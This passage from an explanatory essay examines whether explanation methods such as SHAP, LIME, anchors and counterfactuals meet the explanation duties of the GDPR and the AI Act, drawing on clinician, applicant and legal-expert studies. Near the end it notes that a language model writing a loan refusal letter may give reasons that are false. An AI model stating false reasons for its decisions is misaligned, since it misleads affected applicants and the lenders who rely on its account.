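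Some cases came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and others with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Some clinicians also saw a heatmap with the prediction. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could have noticed the bias.

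| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal model, no heatmap | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points (confidence interval −2.7 to +7.2), so they may have helped slightly, but not enough to undo the damage. Unlike the heatmaps in some of the planted-cue tests, these did contain a warning, but most clinicians evidently didn't act on it.

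A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch a biased model should therefore test whether they can. The AI Act's rules on human oversight also rely partly on doctors to do this. The clinicians in this study answered an online survey, whereas a doctor at the bedside has more information and more reason to be careful, but usually less time.

### Refused applicants

These results don't carry over easily to the people a model's decisions affect. Someone who applies for a loan sees one decision, gets no practice rounds, and has no reason to predict the model's decisions about anyone else.

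People's views of a system also depend heavily on whether they got what they wanted. Pfeuffer reports an online experiment in which 929 people judged AI decisions about who gets a scarce resource. The researchers varied the outcome and how much participants learned about the system. A favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of whether people found the decision fair and trusted the AI. An experiment that compares explanations therefore has to keep the outcome the same, or it will mostly measure people's reactions to the outcome.

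In three experiments published in 2018, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues compared four styles of explanation for imaginary decisions, such as a refused loan. The styles were an attribution, a similar past case, a counterfactual, and statistics about people in the same categories as the applicant. The style affected how fair people found the decision mainly when each person saw several styles, and decisions explained by a similar past case then tended to seem least fair. A real applicant sees only one explanation, so a lender can't count on any of these styles to make a refusal seem fairer.

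Some evidence suggests that counterfactual explanations help people understand a system's decisions. Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne (2022) tested 127 people on a simple system that judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. Some people saw counterfactual explanations ("if you had drunk less, you would have been under the limit"), some saw causal ones ("you were over the limit because of how much you drank"), and some saw none. People given counterfactuals predicted the system's decisions better than people given no explanations, but no better than people given causal ones. They were still more satisfied with their explanations and trusted them more than the causal group did, so people's ratings again did not match how well they predicted the decisions.

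Lawyers find the technical output difficult too. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP values and contrasting cases with a different outcome. Nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information, and judged them largely by whether an applicant could use them to exercise their rights. Nine experts are too few to rank the methods, and a bank could word the same results more clearly. But if specialists in law and AI struggle with a chart of SHAP values, a bank shouldn't send one to an applicant without explaining it in plain language.

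### When explanations reduce appeals

A study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin came closer to measuring what affected people do. A ResponseSource press release of November 2026, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, reports that 859 UK adults imagined a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received no explanation, another learned how the AI worked (a process explanation), and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation). Participants then rated their trust and intention to appeal on seven-point scales.

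Explanations raised confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22, and emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with a process explanation and 4.33 with an outcome explanation. Even with an explanation, the intention to appeal stayed above the middle of the scale, so people on average still leaned towards an appeal.

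The researchers present the gain in trust as a benefit for courts. The fall in appeals is harder to judge, because the law wants explanations partly so that people can challenge decisions. An appeal costs money and months of worry, and somebody who lost rightly is better off without one. Somebody who lost because of an error needs to appeal. A made-up example with 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 100 of them wrong, shows why the average can't settle the question:

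| | Appeals against correct rulings | Appeals against wrong rulings | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 450 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 500 |
| Explanation that reassures everyone equally | 360 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 400 |
| Explanation that helps people recognise errors | 310 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 400 |

Both explanations reduce appeals by a fifth, but the first leaves 60 wrong rulings unchallenged and the second leaves 10. The Dublin figures are group averages, so they are compatible with either.

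Two findings make it more likely that the explanations worked by reassuring people. The process explanation lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as the outcome explanation did, even though it described how the AI worked in general, which gives a person little help in judging their own ruling. Feeling respected also accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. A court can show respect by explaining itself, but a false explanation in the same polite tone could have the same effect.

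Respect still matters. Psychologists who study procedural justice have long found that people care about how an authority reaches a decision as well as about the result. Being heard is part of that process. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) argues that an explanation may not give people a voice unless they can also contest the decision. A lender or court that cites a drop in appeals as proof of better explanations should also show that it isn't leaving more errors uncorrected.

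Few evaluations could show whether people understand and use these explanations. *AI and justice* (Nuffield Foundation, 2026) finds that evaluations of AI in the justice system measure efficiency and task performance well but include too little on comprehension, fairness and whether people see the procedure as legitimate. For refused loans, a direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give each participant an application file with one of several explanations of the refusal. Some files would contain a mistake, such as a €10,000 debt that the applicant has already repaid. The researchers would then count how many people with a faulty file find the mistake and ask for a correction, and how many with a correct file accept the decision.

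## Do these explanations satisfy the legal duties?

A bank that wants to explain to the applicant at (3, 2) why it refused them has to turn a method's output into a letter. The law sets five tests for that letter: whether it explains this particular decision, describes the system accurately, is clear to the recipient, helps them challenge the decision and discloses the system's role. The table shows what five methods would produce for the example network.

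| Method | Letter | Tests it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | "Compared with people who only just get a loan, your debt lowered your score by 1 point and your income lowered it by 0.2." | Challenge, role |
| Similar past cases | "We refused your application because 19 of the 50 past borrowers most like you did not repay." | Truth, challenge, role |
| Counterfactual | "With €10,000 less debt or €10,000 more income, you would have got the loan." | Challenge (in part), role |
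| LIME, with widely spread copies | "With €8,000 more income, you would have got the loan." | Truth, challenge, role |
| Anchor | "We refuse everyone who earns less than €40,000 and owes at least €20,000." | Role |

Every letter fails the test about the system's role because a network's outputs don't show whether a loan officer reviewed them. The bank has to add that information.

The figures in the letter about similar borrowers may be right, but its "because" is false, since the network never looks up past borrowers. A letter based on influence ("The records of these 12 borrowers did most to lower your score") could be true of the finished network, but the applicant could do little with it. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, a study of European and German law, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) recommend against showing affected people any training examples at all, for privacy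 reasons.

To see which letters support a challenge, suppose the applicant has already repaid €10,000 of the debt and the bank's file is out of date. The counterfactual letter would now mislead the applicant, who owes only €10,000 and would conclude that the bank lends only to people with no debt. The anchor letter would reveal the mistake at once, because its rule doesn't fit somebody who owes €10,000. That is partly luck, though. If the rule were "income below €40,000", which is right for 92 per cent of the people it covers, the applicant would notice nothing. It is safer to state the figures:

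> Our software refused your application, and no member of staff reviewed it. It used an income of €30,000 and a debt of €20,000. It would have approved the loan with €10,000 less debt or €10,000 more income, if the other figure had stayed the same. If a figure is wrong or we should know something else, you can send us the evidence, and a member of staff will review the decision.

This letter passes all five tests, but only its third sentence comes from an explanation method. A lender in the United States would also have to state the principal reason. The applicant can't check whether the third sentence is true, and a letter explaining a network with 200 inputs would need a much longer list of figures.

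### Ten methods scored against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) score how well ten popular methods could serve each provision. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, including whether its explanations list features that had no effect (false positives), omit features that had one (false negatives), stay the same for similar inputs and are short. They then decided which properties each provision requires.

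For Article 86 they treat four properties as mandatory: no false positives, no false negatives, stability and brevity. They treat resistance to deliberate manipulation as a partial requirement. The properties fall into three categories (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), and each category gets a weighted average:

category score = Σ λ·s / Σ λ

Here s is the rating divided by 5, and λ is the legal weight, which is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial one. Anchors, for example, got 1 out of 5 for stability and 3 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation, so their robustness score is (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.33. The overall score is the average of the three categories, but it is zero if the method gives the wrong kind of explanation, such as a purely global one where the law requires a local one.

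| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Overall score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (a surrogate made of rules, guided by SHAP values) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The formula is transparent, and a lender that disagrees with a rating can change it and recalculate. But the result depends on the ratings, which are expert judgements. ChatGPT drafted them from the literature, and Sovrano and colleagues revised every one. They state that the ratings are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods and that a high score doesn't prove compliance.

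The ranking held when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they didn't report the same test for the ratings, which seem more doubtful. SHAP gets full marks for avoiding false negatives, yet in an earlier example it gave our applicant's income a value of exactly zero, although income mattered in every comparison. The theorems on attributions also show that a value near zero doesn't mean a feature has no effect. SHAP gets 4 out of 5 for stability, but Hwang and colleagues found that its top feature often changed between runs on one credit dataset. If we lower both faithfulness ratings to 3 and stability to 2, SHAP's overall score falls to 0.58, below Anchors, RuleSHAP and DiCE.

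Dividing the ratings by 5 also gives a method 0.2 for a property it lacks completely. If we rescale the ratings so that 1 counts as zero, SHAP still leads with 0.75, but LIME drops from 0.40 to 0.25.

The ranking covers only methods that work on any model, so it leaves out gradient methods. It also includes no method based on training examples. It doesn't measure whether an explanation helps a person challenge the decision or describes the system's role, although Article 86 explicitly requires that description. The leading method therefore produces a letter that fails two of the five tests. A lender could reasonably use the scores to shortlist methods, but not to decide what to send an applicant.

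### An error nearby is not an error in this decision

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that explanations from counterfactuals, LIME and anchors can't show that the decision was wrong, even if they are accurate. They judge decisions by the lender's own standards. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and since it can't know who will, it sets a threshold, such as an 80 per cent chance of repayment. They distinguish four things that a refused applicant might show:

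| What the applicant shows | Their term | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| "I would have repaid" | Normative contestability | Facts the model did not consider |
| "My figures put me above your threshold" | Epistemic contestability | Errors in the file; equally good models that disagree |
| "You decide wrongly about somebody like me" | Somewhere contestability | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with common sense |
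| "Your estimate is wrong for somebody like me" | Somewhere inaccuracy | A LIME coefficient that conflicts with common sense |

The explanations can establish at most the last two. The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas described how an explanation could expose an error by conflicting with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues later found such a case in German credit data. A decision tree refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't help, so the model must be wrong somewhere. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382, in which case the refusal was correct.

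They picked the most extreme case among all the refused applicants, and the tree was right only 68 per cent of the time, when approving everyone would have been right about 70 per cent of the time. But the argument doesn't depend on a bad model. The example bank refuses someone who earns €49,000 and owes €80,000, and the counterfactual is that it would have approved them with €1,000 more income. The applicant can complain that the bank lends to somebody almost identical, and the bank can reply that it shouldn't have lent to that person either.

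LIME gives even weaker grounds. Freiesleben and colleagues construct a model that makes the right decision about a particular person and everyone with similar data, but the LIME coefficient for that person has the wrong sign. An anchor can also be wrong for some of the people it covers, even if it is right for the person who received it.

All this assumes that common sense is correct, but it may be wrong. A lender can justifiably treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and a very high income may come from unstable self-employment. An error in a nearby case can still be a good reason for a bank to review the file. Freiesleben and colleagues accept such an error as a starting point for a challenge, but consider it too weak to overturn the decision.

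### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

The strongest evidence for most applicants is probably an error in the file. If our applicant proves that the debt is €10,000, the network's score becomes 2 and the bank can't defend the refusal without doubting its model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want lenders to tell people which figures they used and to let them run a limited number of altered applications through the model. This differs little from explainable AI, although they present it as a step beyond. A counterfactual is also the result of an altered application, and "with €10,000 less debt, you would have got the loan" becomes evidence against the refusal once the applicant shows that they don't owe that €10,000.

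An applicant could also point to equally good models that reach different decisions. Suppose the bank retrains its network 100 times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random starting weights, and 70 versions refuse the applicant while 30 approve. At least 30 per cent of the networks the bank might have used are then wrong about this applicant, whichever decision the applicant's figures justify.

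Freiesleben and colleagues prove this lower limit in general, but it applies to the bank's way of building networks, not to the particular refusal. If the refusal was right, the 30 networks that disagreed with it were wrong, and the bank used none of them. The applicant can fairly argue that the decision depended partly on chance, which is a good reason for a human review. Even if all 100 networks agreed, the refusal could still be wrong, since they may have learned from the same bad data.

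The strongest claim a rejected loan applicant can make is "I would have repaid", and the only evidence for it is a fact that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better job. The lender usually has no model that includes such facts, so the applicant has to argue how much they change the chance of repayment and negotiate with the lender. Similarly, a student whom software accuses of cheating can produce early drafts and a version history.

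Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that using more evidence can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions. As stated, the proof holds only for a threshold of 50 per cent. Suppose a lender requires a 92 per cent chance of repayment and every applicant appears to have a 95 per cent chance. It approves them all, and 5 per cent of its decisions are wrong. New evidence then splits the applicants into two equal groups with chances of 100 and 90 per cent. The lender refuses the second group, most of whom would have repaid, so 45 per cent of its decisions are now wrong. More evidence can therefore lead to more mistaken refusals, although refusing can still make sense for the lender because a default costs it far more than a lost customer.

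Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may give people rights to all three kinds of evidence. The case is strong for the figures in the file, since Article 15 gives people access to their own data. Article 22(3) gives them the right to express their view, which fits the submission of new facts. A right to know how often other networks disagree is more speculative. For this, Freiesleben and colleagues rely partly on recital 71, under which firms should minimise errors, but the recital isn't binding. The CJEU required an account of the procedure "actually applied", which doesn't include networks that the bank never used. Fresz and colleagues also warn that measures of a model's confidence could help outsiders work out whose records it was trained on.

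### Is a counterfactual enough?

Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that the usual kinds of explanation shouldn't count as an adequate effort to comply with the GDPR. The CJEU was more lenient in *Dun & Bradstreet*, suggesting that something like a counterfactual could be enough. They disagree partly because the Court wanted people to have enough information to contest a decision, while Freiesleben and colleagues look for enough evidence to win.

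In Radtke's reading, the court accepted counterfactuals as an adequate response to the black-box problem, though with the facts of CK's case in mind. Radtke also mentions limited access to the decision-making tool as a possible way to explain a decision, similar to the access Freiesleben and colleagues want.

Fresz and colleagues, writing before the 2025 ruling, doubted that counterfactuals alone would be enough, because they reveal so little about how the model decided. They recommended adding feature importance, relying partly on an opinion by Priit Pikamäe, an adviser to the Court in the SCHUFA case, who thought that people should generally be told which factors counted and how much weight each had at an aggregate level. The ruling weakens this argument, but the advice is still sensible. For the applicant who earns €49,000 and owes €80,000, a counterfactual about income would not mention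 the debt, which is the most obvious problem.

The legal experts in the study by State and colleagues didn't settle on a method either. Acting as a bank's legal adviser, they assessed SHAP, DiCE and LORE, which gives one rule for the refusal and another for an approval. Their views were mixed, and State and colleagues couldn't call any of the methods compliant with the GDPR. Each expert saw explanations for a customer the model had rightly refused and one it had wrongly refused, and the experts' answers differed little between the two. This is weak evidence because there were so few experts, but it fits the argument that such explanations don't show whether a decision was wrong.

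The official guidance that State and colleagues quote also leaves open the choice between methods such as SHAP and DiCE. It covers the content of an explanation. The EU's data protection authorities recommend that firms tell people what kinds of data they used, why these are relevant and how they built the profile. A lender that relies on a score must be able to explain the score and the reasoning behind it. The CJEU's suggestion comes closer to judging a method, but it concerns a type of statement and doesn't settle which of the many true counterfactuals a lender should give.

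Other scholars doubt that the right achieves much. The article *Dun & Bradstreet: A Pyrrhic Victory* argues that the ruling strengthens people's ability to contest decisions in some ways and weakens it in others. People must get an explanation they can understand, but the Court excluded in-depth technical information and created a burdensome procedure for weighing trade secrets. Few applicants could use a technical file themselves, but a consumer group or expert witness could, and CK's case shows why someone should check.

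Article 86 of the AI Act gets similar criticism. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the provision will probably have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right. *The Right to Explanation* finds Article 86 weak on enforceability and accountability.

Engelfriet (2025) makes the more basic objection in *An Uninterpretable Right* that a legal explanation should give causes and justify the decision, and that statistical models can't meaningfully do either. Our applicant can learn from a counterfactual that €10,000 less debt would have been enough, but not why it is fair to require a gap of €20,000 between income and debt. Engelfriet thinks that technical explanations can help with audits but can't by themselves make an algorithm accountable.

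*How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) also distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. It concludes that European law requires both to some degree, for the decision-making process as well as the result. On this reading, the bank would have to justify its threshold, its choice of data and its staff's role, which no explanation method could do for it.

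It is unclear how much of this the right to an explanation includes. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the CJEU required the agency to explain the principles it applied, but not to show that they were good. An applicant who thinks the principles are unfair may have a better claim under discrimination or consumer law. But Article 86 covers the system's role in the procedure as well as the main elements of the decision, so a bank that describes only its network's calculation has probably not done enough.

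Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues also raise the problem that an explanation method may be less faithful for some groups of people than for others, which average scores can hide. A lender's surrogate could match the network for 95 per cent of applicants and still produce false explanations for most of the self-employed ones. The lender should therefore check the match separately for each group.

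### What operators need

For Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act, which concern operators, Sovrano and colleagues look for both global and local explanations. SHAP again scores highest, at 0.84, followed by RuleSHAP at 0.70 and partial dependence plots at 0.65. Partial dependence plots show how the average output changes with one feature. Sovrano and colleagues suggest showing operators simple rules or trees and keeping the SHAP results in the technical file.

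Under the German Federal Court of Justice's 2011 ISION ruling, a company director who takes expert advice must check carefully whether it is plausible, and can be liable for damage if they don't. Some lawyers think a director can check an AI system's output this way by comparing it with experience and market knowledge. But Fresz and colleagues think the director has to examine the advice itself for wrong assumptions, missing information and contradictions, which is impossible if the system gives only a number.

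For this check, Fresz and colleagues recommend a correct and complete explanation, an estimate of the model's confidence and a permanent record. They consider feature-importance methods such as SHAP the simplest option. They also suggest running several methods, because most current ones don't guarantee correctness. This is difficult because the methods can disagree, as Krishna and colleagues documented, and Fresz and colleagues admit that there is no established way to resolve such disagreements.

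The *JAMA* study of clinicians suggests that even a correct explanation may not help operators notice errors, so a provider would be wise to test explanations with operators on cases that the system gets wrong.

### When somebody else runs the model

In a November 2026 analysis, *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot writes that the organisation that owes the explanation often lacks the evidence for it. An AI-assisted lending decision may involve a model from one company, data from another and business rules that the lender wrote. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds.

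A lender that explains a vendor's network by submitting altered applications has to know that it is querying the same model that was used to refuse the applicant. Vendors update and replace their models, so a system's behaviour can change over time. If the vendor replaced the network a week after the refusal, a counterfactual from the new network could be accurate for that network but wrong for the one used in the decision.

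Fresz and colleagues consider it unnecessary to compute explanations for everyone in advance, because most people never ask for one. Computing them on request works if someone keeps the exact model and input. Otherwise, the lender should compute at least a basic explanation when it makes the decision. If a vendor supplies the model, the lender can require it by contract to keep old versions, answer test queries and hand over the information an applicant is entitled to. A lender that can't get these terms should consider whether it can lawfully use the score, since the Consumer Credit Directive requires it to explain the assessment even if someone else built the model.

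Decisions made with language models require even more records. If a bank uses one to assess a loan file, the answer may depend on the wording of the prompt, the documents that the software retrieved and any later processing. Piernot lists these among the things companies often fail to log. Without these records, nobody can repeat the decision, and the bank can't show which procedure it "actually applied".

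A language model can also write the refusal letter, and the result will probably be clear and polite. But the model generates its reasons in the same way as any other text, so they could easily be false. If the letter gives the debt as the reason, the bank can check this by lowering the debt in the file, leaving everything else unchanged and rerunning the model that made the decision.

One run may not be enough, because many systems generate text partly at random and can give different answers for the same file. Suppose the bank runs the unchanged file 100 times and gets 60 refusals and 40 approvals. It would then be too definite to say "With €10,000 less debt, you would have got the loan", since the applicant might have got the loan on another run with the same debt. The bank could instead report how much the chance of approval rises with less debt. An applicant who learned about the 40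 approvals would have a strong argument for a human review, much like an applicant who gets different decisions from equally good networks.
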